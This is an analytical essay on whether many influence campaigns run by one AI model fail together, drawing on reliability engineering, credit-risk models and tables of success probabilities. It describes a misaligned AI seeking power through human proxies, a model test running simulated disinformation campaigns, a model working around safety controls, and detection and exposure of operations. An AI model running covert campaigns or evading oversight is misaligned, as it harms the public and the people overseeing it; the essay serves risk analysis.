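# Correlated failure among influence campaigns run by one AI model

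## Why many attempts by one model may not be many chances

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what a group of people believes or does. Some campaigns, such as election broadcasts, are open about their source, while others hide it. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), a report by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines covert operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while concealing who is acting and why. These operations used to need a lot of people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of what it posted, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper uses this case to illustrate how cost and slow revision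 limit campaigns that people run by hand.

A large language model removes much of that cost. It is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write new text on instruction, and it stores what it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights. Thousands of copies with the same weights can run at once, each writing as a different invented person. A common argument is that if attempts cost almost nothing, making enough of them will produce a success, even if each is unlikely to succeed. For campaigns that a single model writes, this argument holds only to the extent that the campaigns succeed or fail independently.

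### The arithmetic of many attempts

Take an attempt, or campaign, to be one effort to win a defined audience to a goal, such as turning the members of one trade union against a candidate. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that knowing the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Each attempt fails with probability 1−p, all n fail with probability (1−p) multiplied by itself n times, and so

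$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

The top row shows the usual argument. A single attempt with p = 0.01 is very unlikely to succeed, but a hundred such attempts are more likely than not to produce at least one success, and five hundred almost certainly will.

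People in computer security have used the same calculation for years. In 2016 the software developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss read in a survey of data breaches that about 12% of phishing emails, which trick people into opening harmful files, led to a click. He concluded that an attacker needs to send about 35 of them for a 99% chance of at least one success. His calculation uses the formula with p = 0.12 and assumes that each email succeeds or fails independently of the others. If all 35 go to one company whose mail filter blocks the attachment, the chance that any of them succeeds is close to zero.

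The blog post *slightly super persuasion will do* applies similar reasoning to a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, that seeks power by helping human proxies take over a nation. The author concedes that most people with such ambitions fail and that luck plays some part, so the AI should take "a portfolio approach": back many proxies and put more behind those who make progress. The post gives no figure for p. A friend of the author objects that societies notice strange events and push back, whereas software has no defence against a new exploit until somebody patches it. If that is right, an early attempt that people notice lowers the odds of the later ones, so the attempts are not independent. The author answers with Lenin, Bonaparte and others who did take power. Those examples are a good reason to think p is above zero, but they leave open whether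 a hundred attempts backed by the same AI would be a hundred independent chances.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the operator knows p and that p is the same for every attempt. Letting p vary does not by itself reduce the chance of success. If 250 of the 500 attempts have a 2% chance and the other 250 have none, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%, slightly higher than if all 500 had a 1% chance. Getting p wrong matters more. An operator who believes each attempt has a 1% chance, when the true figure is 0.01%, expects near-certain success from 500 attempts but has only about a 5% chance.

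The other assumption is that the outcomes don't affect one another or depend on anything in common. Someone who buys 500 lottery tickets with the same numbers has only one chance of winning. If 500 campaigns similarly all succeeded or all failed together, the probability of a success would stay at 1% instead of rising to 99.3%. The probability for real campaigns is presumably somewhere between those figures. Dependence can also help the operator. Schroeder and colleagues, in their paper on swarms, expect AI-run accounts to test huge numbers of message variants on live audiences and share the most effective ones with one another, which would make later attempts better than earlier ones.

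### How one model runs many campaigns

A persona is an invented identity, with its own name, history and voice, through which a model or a person posts. For a language model, a persona can be just a few lines of instruction. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, wrote eight personas from one template that specified an ideology, a style, a tone and a stance towards the other speaker. One was far left, concise and motivational, with instructions to disagree. He had each of four small models that run on a good laptop reply, in every persona, to 180 threads from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it.

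The models produced 11,520 replies and refused none of the requests. One of the four models under test then scored how well each reply fitted its persona, and the median for each model lay between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. The choice of persona affected the scores far more than the choice of model did. Olejnik did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone, but the experiment supports the narrower claim that a single model can keep several political voices distinct, at least as a language model scores them.

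Olejnik's *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), a plain-language companion piece, describes campaigns with different degrees of automation. At one end, a person writes and posts, perhaps with AI help on a draft. In the middle, a person designs the campaign and picks from what the model writes. At the other end, a person sets only the objectives and rules, and software does the rest. One component drafts replies, another scores them, and a controller decides which to post. A memory keeps track of earlier exchanges, a scheduler handles the timing, and an optimiser measures what worked. The operator can start another campaign by writing new persona descriptions and a new goal. The underlying model, the single set of trained weights that writes or directs the campaigns, stays the same, and the other components may too.

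Real cases range from crude to fairly elaborate. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six posts from six X accounts, all matching a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes a more elaborate case, in which a commercial operator ran over 100 accounts on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude to write comments in the appropriate languages, keep each persona consistent, and decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though nothing they posted went viral.

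That case also shows how easily one can miscount n. A hundred personas that push one goal on one audience count as one attempt, so the operator in Anthropic's report made roughly as many attempts as its clients had separate goals and audiences. *Malicious AI swarm* is the current term for a group of AI agents that keep persistent identities and adapt as they pursue a shared aim. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the threat in Africa, counts agents as coordinated when a common campaign objective organises their actions, even if the personas look independent. Fifty such accounts look like fifty opinions to a reader, but adding them to a campaign does not increase n.

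How far a current model could go alone is clearer than it was a year ago. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a test in which the model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. It could open or acquire accounts, post, and track results, while bans and rate limits tested whether it would adapt. In one scenario the goal was to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it was to inflame divisions within a country. A version with reduced harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, reached median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 at the hardest level, up from 24.0 and 23.5 for its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. The fully trained versions refused the tasks. In July, Anthropic had still judged another model, Claude Opus 5, to be well below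 the capability needed to run an autonomous operation.

These scores measure how well the model carries out a campaign. They give no value for p, because Claude simulated the people the model was trying to influence, and Anthropic treats the effect on real audiences as unestablished.

### Who directs the campaigns

The operator is whoever directs the campaigns. It may be a state, a firm or a person using a model as a tool. In misalignment scenarios, it is the model itself, acting for its own ends.

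The real cases known so far are mostly of the first kind. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, including scam and hacking networks, and says the people behind them were adding AI to methods they already had. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write as invented Chinese immigrants and US residents, and to get code for logging in and managing interactions across several platforms. In the Russian case of August 2026, people prompting in Russian had ChatGPT write posts promoting a sham research institute, whose articles they had mostly copied from elsewhere.

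This record comes largely from the companies that sell access to models, and it probably leaves out the more careful operators. Olejnik argues that a serious covert operation would download an open model instead of using a hosted one, because the provider of a hosted model can watch the operation and shut it down.

The second kind of operator is so far theoretical. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that an AI that can shift beliefs but cannot yet seize physical infrastructure would do best to build broad human support before seeking power. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives reasons to expect many AI systems to fail at the same time, rather than one system behaving badly alone. In practice, Anthropic's monitoring of the internal use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of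 the completions it checked, and in those cases the model was trying to finish a user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. This evidence comes from one company, covers one model, and concerns coding and office work more than politics.

Campaigns that a misaligned model runs for itself would probably be less independent of one another than those run by a human operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that human operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. A misaligned model would presumably rely mostly on copies of itself, so whatever those copies have in common would be present in every campaign it started.

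### Three ways attempts can be tied together

**Failing to persuade for the same reason.** If a model misjudges what an audience cares about, every copy of it would make the same mistake, and the campaigns could all fail to persuade even if no one detected them. In the same way, someone without a nursing licence would be turned down for a hundred nursing jobs, however much they varied the covering letter. Olejnik found that the persona shapes the output more than the model does, so an operator might get some variety by changing personas. But a sarcastic persona and an empathetic one can still make the same weak argument, and his scores for style, tone and stance would not show this.

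Personas or campaigns run by one model may share a signature, which is any observable regularity of style, behaviour or infrastructure. Suppose a restaurant owner posts twenty glowing reviews under twenty names and misspells "delicious" the same way in each. The reviews may all convince readers until somebody reads them side by side. Platforms automate this comparison. Schroeder and colleagues explain in their paper on swarms that detection generally relies on activity so similar across accounts that it is unlikely to be independent. They also expect varied posting times and fitting slang to get past older detectors.

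Olejnik thinks the consistency of his personas might give them away, because a voice that hardly changes from topic to topic may indicate a machine. Other signs have little to do with the model. Olejnik observes that operators can switch models in an afternoon but tend to keep the same servers and scheduling software.

**One exposure can lead to others.** A campaign is exposed when a platform, provider, researcher or audience discovers that it is not what it claims to be. Investigators can then use a shared signature or the provider's records to find the model's other campaigns. OpenAI's investigation of the Russian operation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website, a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia and a set of Telegram channels.

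Whether discovering one campaign exposes others depends largely on who discovers it. A reader who spots a fake commenter under a local news story learns nothing about a campaign in another country, but the company whose model wrote both may be able to see both. Exposure is also not always a failure. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome it, because news of manipulation can sow as much confusion as a successful deception.

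## How correlation changes the chance that at least one attempt succeeds

The 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds, at 1% each, is too high if the attempts share causes of failure. The size of the error depends on how strongly the outcomes are correlated and on what causes the correlation. Reliability engineers face the same problem when backup parts fail together, as do credit analysts when borrowers default together. Their models give a good idea of the range of possible answers for influence campaigns.

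### When nobody knows the chance of success

The simplest connection between attempts is a single probability of success, P, which applies to all of them and which nobody knows. The underlying model may be good or bad at changing political opinions, and whichever it is will hold for every campaign it writes. For any given value of P the attempts are independent, and all n fail with probability (1−P)ⁿ. Averaging over the values P might have gives

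$$\Pr(\text{at least one success}) = 1-E\left[(1-P)^n\right],$$

where E means the average, with each value of P weighted by how likely it is. Statisticians call this a mixture model.

Let p be the average value of P. The mixture can never give a higher chance of at least one success than n independent attempts with a chance of p each. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1−x)ⁿ when each succeeds with chance x. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so a straight line between two points on it runs above it. Averaging the chance of total failure over two values of P therefore gives a larger number than calculating it at their average. Jensen's inequality extends this result to any distribution of P.

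An operator might think it equally likely that every attempt has a 2% chance of success and that every attempt has none. The average chance per attempt is then 1%. If the true chance is 2%, 500 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success, and if it is zero they can't, so the overall chance is about 50%. In the earlier case the average was also 1%, but the overall chance was 99.4% because the operator was sure that 250 of the attempts had a 2% chance each.

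No attempt in this example affects any other, and no platform is comparing accounts. The attempts are dependent only because P is unknown and each failure is evidence about the value they all share. After 100 failures in a row, the operator should lower the probability of the 2% case from 50% to about 12%. The chance that the next attempt succeeds then falls from 1% to about 0.23%. Anyone estimating the odds for a model with no record of persuading real audiences is in a similar position, because their average covers a wide range of possible values.

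The correlation between two attempts, ρ, measures how strongly their outcomes move together, from 0 (uncorrelated) to 1 (identical). In a mixture model it is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{p(1-p)},$$

where the variance, Var(P), is the average squared distance of P from its mean. If everyone knows P exactly, the variance is zero and so is ρ. If P can only be 0 or 1, then ρ is 1. In the example above ρ is only about 0.01, yet it halves the chance of success from 500 attempts.

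### From a slight correlation to a shared flaw

Two possible values of P make a crude example. For a smoother spread the usual choice is the beta distribution, which covers all values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a+b), and it gives ρ = 1/(a+b+1). The number of successes then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, and the chance that all n attempts fail is

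$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}.$$

For p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. The table gives the chance of at least one success for several correlations, holding the average chance per attempt at 1%.

| Correlation ρ | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.2% | 50% | 83% | 99.0% |
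| 0.1 | 6.8% | 20.5% | 31% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 9.3% |

With ten attempts, correlation barely changes the chance of at least one success unless it is strong. With hundreds, it lowers that chance a great deal, and the argument that cheap attempts make success likely depends on large numbers. If attempts are independent, an operator needs 69 for a 50% chance of success and 230 for a 90% chance. At ρ = 0.1, the operator needs nearly 19,000 for a 50% chance and about a trillion for a 90% chance, because each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the chance that they all fail by only about a fifth.

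The returns diminish so quickly because the operator most likely has a model that almost never persuades anyone, and otherwise a few dozen attempts are often enough. Under this distribution, there is about a 55% chance that P is below 1 in 10,000 and only about a 6% chance that it is above 1 in 20. There is no reason specific to persuasion for choosing the beta distribution. People mostly use it because the algebra is easy.

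A more severe case is a flaw that makes every attempt fail. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the underlying model writes in a way the intended audiences will always dismiss, and that without this flaw each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. The average chance per attempt is again 1%. A hundred attempts now give a 10% chance of at least one success, and a million give no more than that, because extra attempts don't remove the flaw. The correlation is about 0.09, slightly less than in the beta-binomial case, where 10,000 attempts gave a 47% chance of at least one success.

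This is as bad as it gets for the operator. For any mixture with a given p and ρ, the chance of success from an unlimited number of attempts is at least

$$\frac{p}{p+\rho(1-p)},$$

and a flaw that dooms either all attempts or none brings the chance down to exactly that level. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1 the minimum is 9.2%.

### What reliability engineers use

Engineers often install several parts that can do the same job and connect them in parallel, so that the system works as long as one part does. An operator who needs only one success is in the same position, and the same formula applies if the parts fail independently.

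A lecture by Zio (2025) on dependent failures shows how large the error from assuming independence can be. In its example, each part fails with probability 0.2, and the target is a system failure probability below 1 in 10 billion. Fifteen parts in parallel meet the target if they fail independently, with a calculated failure probability of about 3 in 100 billion. But all the parts draw on one power supply, which fails with probability 1 in 100,000. The system is therefore about 300,000 times more likely to fail than calculated, and adding a sixteenth part would not noticeably reduce that risk.

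The power supply's failure is a common-cause event, a single event that makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) accounts for such events by splitting each part's failure rate into one portion for failures that affect only that part and another for events that disable the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the share of the total failure rate that comes from common-cause events.

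If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. With a beta factor (β) of 10%, a common cause disables both once in 10,000 uses, and separate failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million. Losing both pumps is therefore about a hundred times more likely than if they were independent. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give 1% to 10% as the typical range of beta for well-designed redundant equipment. They expect higher values where parts share an environment, a design or maintenance.

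In this model, either one part fails alone or all of them fail, so MIT OCW's *Key Characteristics of the Parametric Models*, a teaching table, lists a frequency of zero for every number of failures in between. This is not a limitation with two parts. For larger groups, Kvam (1993) points out in *Computational problems with binomial failure rate model* that the method overstates the danger unless every common-cause event makes the whole group fail.

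The binomial failure rate model fills the gap. William Vesely developed it for nuclear plants, and Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, worked out how to estimate its parameters from failure records. Parts fail alone at some constant rate. Shocks also strike the system at a rate μ, and each part that a shock reaches fails with probability h, independently of the others. In 1986, as Kvam recounts, Atwood added lethal shocks, which arrive at a rate ω and destroy everything. For a group of m parts, the rate of events in which exactly k fail together, for k of 2 or more, is

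$$\mu\binom{m}{k}h^k(1-h)^{m-k},$$

with ω added when k = m.

Campaigns can plausibly suffer both kinds of shock. A provider that cuts off the operator's access to the model ends all of them, while an updated spam filter might end some and miss others. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a lethal shock before the campaigns finish, and separately a 50% chance of a milder one that ends each campaign with probability one half. A campaign that survives has a 1% chance of success. A hundred campaigns then give a 41% chance of at least one success and 500 give 76%, but no number can give more than 80%. Some of this loss is simply a lower average, since shocks reduce each campaign's chance from 1% to 0.6%. Independent campaigns at 0.6% would still reach 95% with 500 attempts. An operator can make up for the milder shock by running more campaigns, but has no such remedy for the lethal one. (How the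 exposure of one campaign might end the others is a separate problem, because there the shock starts inside the group.)

Using these models requires deciding which failures had a common cause, which is often guesswork. Atwood describes a report in which 96 control rods in a nuclear reactor failed to insert fully. The report suggested that oil had leaked past 96 independent piston seals. Atwood did not believe in such a coincidence and assumed the reporter had missed a common cause. But he then had to ask how to classify a report of a single leaking seal, which might be an isolated fault or a shared one that had so far appeared in only one place. Similarly, a campaign may fail because its own message was clumsy or because the model has a habit that spoils everything it writes, and one failure is not enough evidence to tell which.

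### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Sharing parts or designs is only one source of correlation. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams do not guarantee independent failures. They defined θ(x) as the probability that a program picked at random from all those programmers might write to the specification would fail on input x. They called θ an intensity function, and later writers call it a difficulty function. Two versions picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so across all inputs the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ². If failures were independent, that chance would be the square of the average of θ. The actual chance exceeds this by the variance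 of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Their illustration uses two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins, each shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time rather than 25%. Neither coin affects the other, and the extra percentage point arises only because both are tossed under the same conditions.

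The effect can be much larger with software. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and that the user wants a majority vote to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions are enough if they fail independently, but seventeen are needed if some inputs are harder than others, under a plausible-looking spread of difficulty in which at most a tenth of programmers get any given input wrong. Eckhardt and Lee made up this spread because nobody had measured one. Knight and Leveson later tested 27 versions that programmers had written separately and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

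An operator who gave each campaign to a different company's model would still see them fail together if they all targeted an audience that nobody can persuade. Some correlation between copies of one model therefore has nothing to do with their being copies, and an experiment can separate the effect of using copies from the effect of a shared task only by including other models for comparison.

Correlation also depends on whether the campaigns face the same conditions. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all versions run on the same input, so a hard input makes each of them more likely to fail. Campaigns aimed at a Polish trade union and a Brazilian church face different audiences, and the difficulty of one is a poor guide to the difficulty of the other. If the operator picks each audience independently at random, differences in difficulty create no correlation. Correlation arises when something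 changes the difficulty for many audiences at once, such as a scandal about AI-written propaganda that makes people everywhere more suspicious.

Attempts can even be negatively correlated, so that one tends to succeed where another fails. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may happen to fail on separate inputs. An operator could aim for this. If an audience will respond either to fear or to reassurance and nobody knows which, running one campaign of each type gives a better chance of at least one success than running two of the same type. Mixture models treat all attempts as interchangeable, so they leave this out, and the ceiling from Jensen's inequality does not apply to an operator who hedges well. But to hedge, the operator has to know which differences between campaigns matter to the audience.

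### Why published beta factors do not carry over

It is tempting to take a typical beta factor, say 10%, and apply it to campaigns. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, do use the beta factor for AI, to model what happens when one AI system checks another. In their model a shared component makes all the checkers miss a fault with probability γ, and otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. A fault gets past k checkers with probability

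$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)q^k,$$

which levels off at γ however many checkers there are. If one reads "attempt fails" for "checker misses", this is the shared flaw from earlier, with γ = 0.9 and q = 0.9.

The formula carries over, but the engineers' values for β don't, because they come from equipment that rarely fails. When a pump works 999 times out of 1,000, two unrelated failures at once are so unlikely that common causes account for almost all the risk of losing both pumps, even if they cause only a small share of failures. A β of 0.1 makes that loss about a hundred times more likely. Most attempts at persuasion fail anyway. If each attempt fails 99% of the time, the same β gives about a 10% chance that a common cause makes every attempt fail. A hundred attempts still have a 61% chance of at least one success, only slightly below the 63% for independent attempts.

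For the shared flaw, the difference goes the other way, and β is much larger than ρ. Each attempt fails 99% of the time, and the flaw accounts for 90 of those 99 percentage points, so β is 0.91. ρ is only about 0.09 because two attempts that nearly always fail will mostly have the same outcome whether or not they share a cause. Someone who read ρ = 0.09 as a beta factor of 9% would predict about a 90% chance of at least one success from unlimited attempts, when the true figure is 10%.

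Common causes are also harder to find where failure is normal. When two reliable pumps stop within an hour of each other, an engineer suspects a connection. But a hundred independent campaigns with a 1% chance each will all fail 37% of the time, so a hundred failures are only weak evidence of a common cause. An investigator would have to look at how the campaigns failed, or compare them with another model's campaigns aimed at similar audiences.

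Ghanem and Al-Bander show that one checker with no shared components can help more than any number of checkers that share them, as long as the common failure is likely enough. For the operator with a 90% chance of a fatal flaw, splitting 100 attempts between two models whose flaws are independent raises the chance of success from 10% to about 19%, while adding a million attempts by the original model would leave it at 10%. This gain depends on the two models' flaws being unrelated, and the difficulty function is a reason to doubt that they would be.

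### Why diversification stops helping

Investors spread their money because one bad investment matters less among many. How well this works depends on correlation. Suppose someone divides money equally among n investments, each with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the total contains n terms of σ², one for each investment, and n(n−1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

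$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\sigma^2.$$

As n grows the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρσ². No amount of diversification takes the variance below that floor.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, σ² is p(1−p) = 0.0099. With ρ = 0.1, the floor is 0.00099, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 3.1 percentage points. So even over very many campaigns, the overall success rate remains uncertain, with an average of 1% and a standard deviation about three times as large. If the attempts are independent, the standard deviation is already down to 1 percentage point at n = 100 and keeps shrinking towards zero as n grows.

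Another way to put this is to ask how many independent attempts would give the same variance. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the expression above gives the effective number,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the average result of 100 attempts has the same variance as the average of 9.2 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 10 independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the formula behind these figures from survey sampling, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers, and apply it to AI auditors. They note that at ρ = 0.5, any number of auditors provides at most the equivalent of two independent opinions.

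Putting the effective number of attempts into the formula for independent attempts gives a much lower chance of at least one success than the beta-binomial model does with the same p and ρ. For a hundred attempts at ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 1 − 0.99^9.2, or about 9%, while the beta-binomial model gives 20.5%. At 10,000 attempts, the figures are 9.6% and 47%.

The shortcut fails because the chance of at least one success depends on how likely P is to be very close to zero. The effective number matches the variance of the success rate, which does not determine that likelihood. The shortcut also leaves out most of the expected successes. A hundred attempts at 1% produce one success on average, whatever their correlation, while 9.2 attempts produce only 0.09. The shortcut's result is close to the 9.2% for a flaw that dooms all attempts or none, so when p is much smaller than ρ one can treat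 it as roughly the worst case, but not as the likely one.

### One common factor

Banks need the whole distribution of losses, because a bank that survives an average year may fail in a bad one. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, sets out a model that became standard for this purpose. Each borrower i has a score

$$X_i=\sqrt{r}\,Y+\sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i,$$

where Y is a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and r is the correlation between any two scores. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets so that the overall default probability is p.

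Once Y is fixed, the borrowers are independent and each defaults with probability

$$p(Y)=N\!\left(\frac{N^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{r}\,Y}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right),$$

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the mixture model again, with p(Y) in place of P. To get the chance that none of n borrowers defaults, one averages (1−p(Y))ⁿ over Y, as in the exact formula that Vasicek (1991), in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution*, gives for a portfolio of any size. For campaigns one can read "default" as "success" and let Y stand for anything that makes all of them harder or easier, such as the public mood or the persuasive skill of the underlying model.

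In a very large portfolio, each borrower's own luck averages out, and the share of loans that default depends only on Y. When r is above one half, the distribution of that share is U-shaped, so the most likely values are near 0 or 1. As r approaches 1, either everyone defaults or nobody does. Even moderate values of r produce long tails. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.4, a bank that wants to survive all but one outcome in a thousand needs enough capital to cover losses 11 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.1 if losses were normally distributed.

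For rare outcomes, the correlation between the underlying scores, r, is much larger than the correlation between the outcomes themselves, ρ. In Vasicek's example r is 0.4, but the standard deviation he reports, 0.0277, implies that ρ is only about 0.08. Someone comparing correlations from different studies of AI models would have to check which of the two each study reports.

Vasicek checked his formula against a simulation of a real bank portfolio, with 479 loans of very different sizes and 14 common factors, and it fitted the tail reasonably well. No such check exists for campaigns. Kupiec points out in *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk* that the standard version also treats the default probability, p, as fixed and known. Banks can estimate p from long loan records, but nobody has a comparable record for AI persuasion, so uncertainty about p would add to the correlation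 from the common factor.

### The same correlation can give very different answers

The models above can have the same p and ρ and still give very different chances of at least one success. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) provides another model. It studies teams of AI agents that vote on an answer, and assumes that agents built on the same model share some of their errors. In its model, all the agents have the same outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. If we apply this to a hundred attempts at persuasion with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 57%. The table compares this result with those of the other models at the same p and ρ, which for Vasicek's model means setting r to about 0.46.

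| What connects the attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared flaw that dooms all or none | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| A shared P with a beta distribution | 20.5% | 31% | 47% |
| A common factor, as in Vasicek | 26% | 45% | 76% |
| An occasional shared outcome, as in Liu and colleagues | 57% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Nothing (ρ = 0) | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

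At the same correlation, a hundred attempts can thus have anything from a 9% to a 57% chance of at least one success, depending on how often the shared cause makes them all fail. In Liu and colleagues' model, the attempts are fully independent nine times out of ten, each with its normal 1% chance. With a shared flaw, all the attempts are bound to fail roughly nine times out of ten.

Engineers find the same with equipment. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of simultaneous failure, all set to have the same dependence between any two parts. In systems of 30 parts with a pairwise beta factor of 50%, the average number of parts lost in the first failure ranged from about 2 in one model to 15 in another. Ghanem and Al-Bander explain that a pairwise correlation fixes only the mean and variance of the shared failure probability. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted in 1985 that a single correlation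 coefficient could describe how programs fail together. An experiment that measures only how often pairs of copies fail together therefore cannot show how likely it is that at least one of a hundred copies will succeed. It would also need to measure larger groups, particularly how often all the copies in a group fail.

The cause of failure determines which row is closest to real campaigns. A weakness in the model's weights is present in every attempt from the start, which suggests the upper rows. A provider's outage or a week of distracting news ruins whatever is running at the time but doesn't affect later campaigns, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues model. An operator probably faces both, but the weakness in the weights is the one that running more copies of the model cannot fix. It would also be harder for someone planning campaigns to notice, because every copy they asked for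 advice would have it too.

### Fewer successes, but more of them at once

Correlation leaves the expected number of successes unchanged but makes it less likely that at least one attempt succeeds, so when successes occur, there are more of them on average. An operator with at least one success has an average of 1.6 if attempts are independent, 4.9 in the beta-binomial case with ρ = 0.1, and about 11 with the shared flaw.

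Correlation changes the tail even more. The chance that ten or more of a hundred attempts succeed is about one in 13 million if the attempts are independent, and 2.9% in the beta-binomial case. The same effect is why banks must hold so much capital against a bad year. Correlation is a handicap for an operator who needs only one success, but it may be the only realistic way to get many at the same time, for instance to win over several countries' electorates in the same season.

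When attempts are correlated, a first success also provides more information about the others. In any mixture with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, learning that one attempt succeeded raises the probability that any other attempt succeeds from 1% to 10.9%. People who discover one successful campaign by a model would then have good reason to expect others, even before finding any link between the accounts.

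## How the exposure of one campaign can end the others

Each campaign an operator adds is another chance of success, but also another chance of discovery by platforms, researchers or readers. Exposure differs in this way from a provider's outage or a scandal about AI propaganda, which originates outside the campaigns and is no more likely when there are more of them. Whether the extra chances of success outweigh the extra risk of discovery depends largely on the linkage probability, ℓ, which is the chance that exposing one campaign leads to the exposure of the others.

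### A race between success and exposure

A simple race makes the trade-off concrete. It is an illustration rather than a published result, and nobody has measured the rates in it. Suppose each live campaign succeeds at a constant rate μ and meets exposure at a constant rate λ, and the operator wins as soon as one campaign succeeds. A campaign running alone wins if success comes first, which has probability

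$$s=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

If exposures are 99 times as frequent as successes, s is 1%.

Now let n campaigns run at once, and suppose that any exposure ends them all. Together they succeed at rate nμ and are exposed at rate nλ. The first event of either kind decides the outcome, and it is a success with probability nμ/(nμ+nλ), which again equals s. Five hundred campaigns therefore have the same 1% chance of success as one, but they reach an outcome 500 times sooner on average.

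Most exposures would presumably not reach that far. Suppose an exposure always ends the campaign concerned and, with probability ℓ, all the others too. Let Pₙ be the chance that n campaigns produce a success. The first event is a success with probability s. Otherwise it is an exposure, and with probability 1−ℓ the remaining n−1 campaigns carry on as before. So

$$P_n=s+(1-s)(1-\ell)\,P_{n-1},\qquad P_0=0.$$

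Applying this repeatedly gives a geometric series, whose sum is

$$P_n=\frac{s\,(1-r^n)}{1-r},\qquad r=(1-s)(1-\ell).$$

With ℓ = 0 this reduces to the formula for independent attempts. As n grows, rⁿ vanishes and the chance approaches a ceiling of

$$\frac{s}{s+\ell-s\ell}.$$

The table shows the chance of at least one success when s is 1%.

| Linkage probability ℓ | 10 campaigns | 100 campaigns | 500 campaigns | Ceiling |
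|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 61% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| 0.01 | 9.2% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

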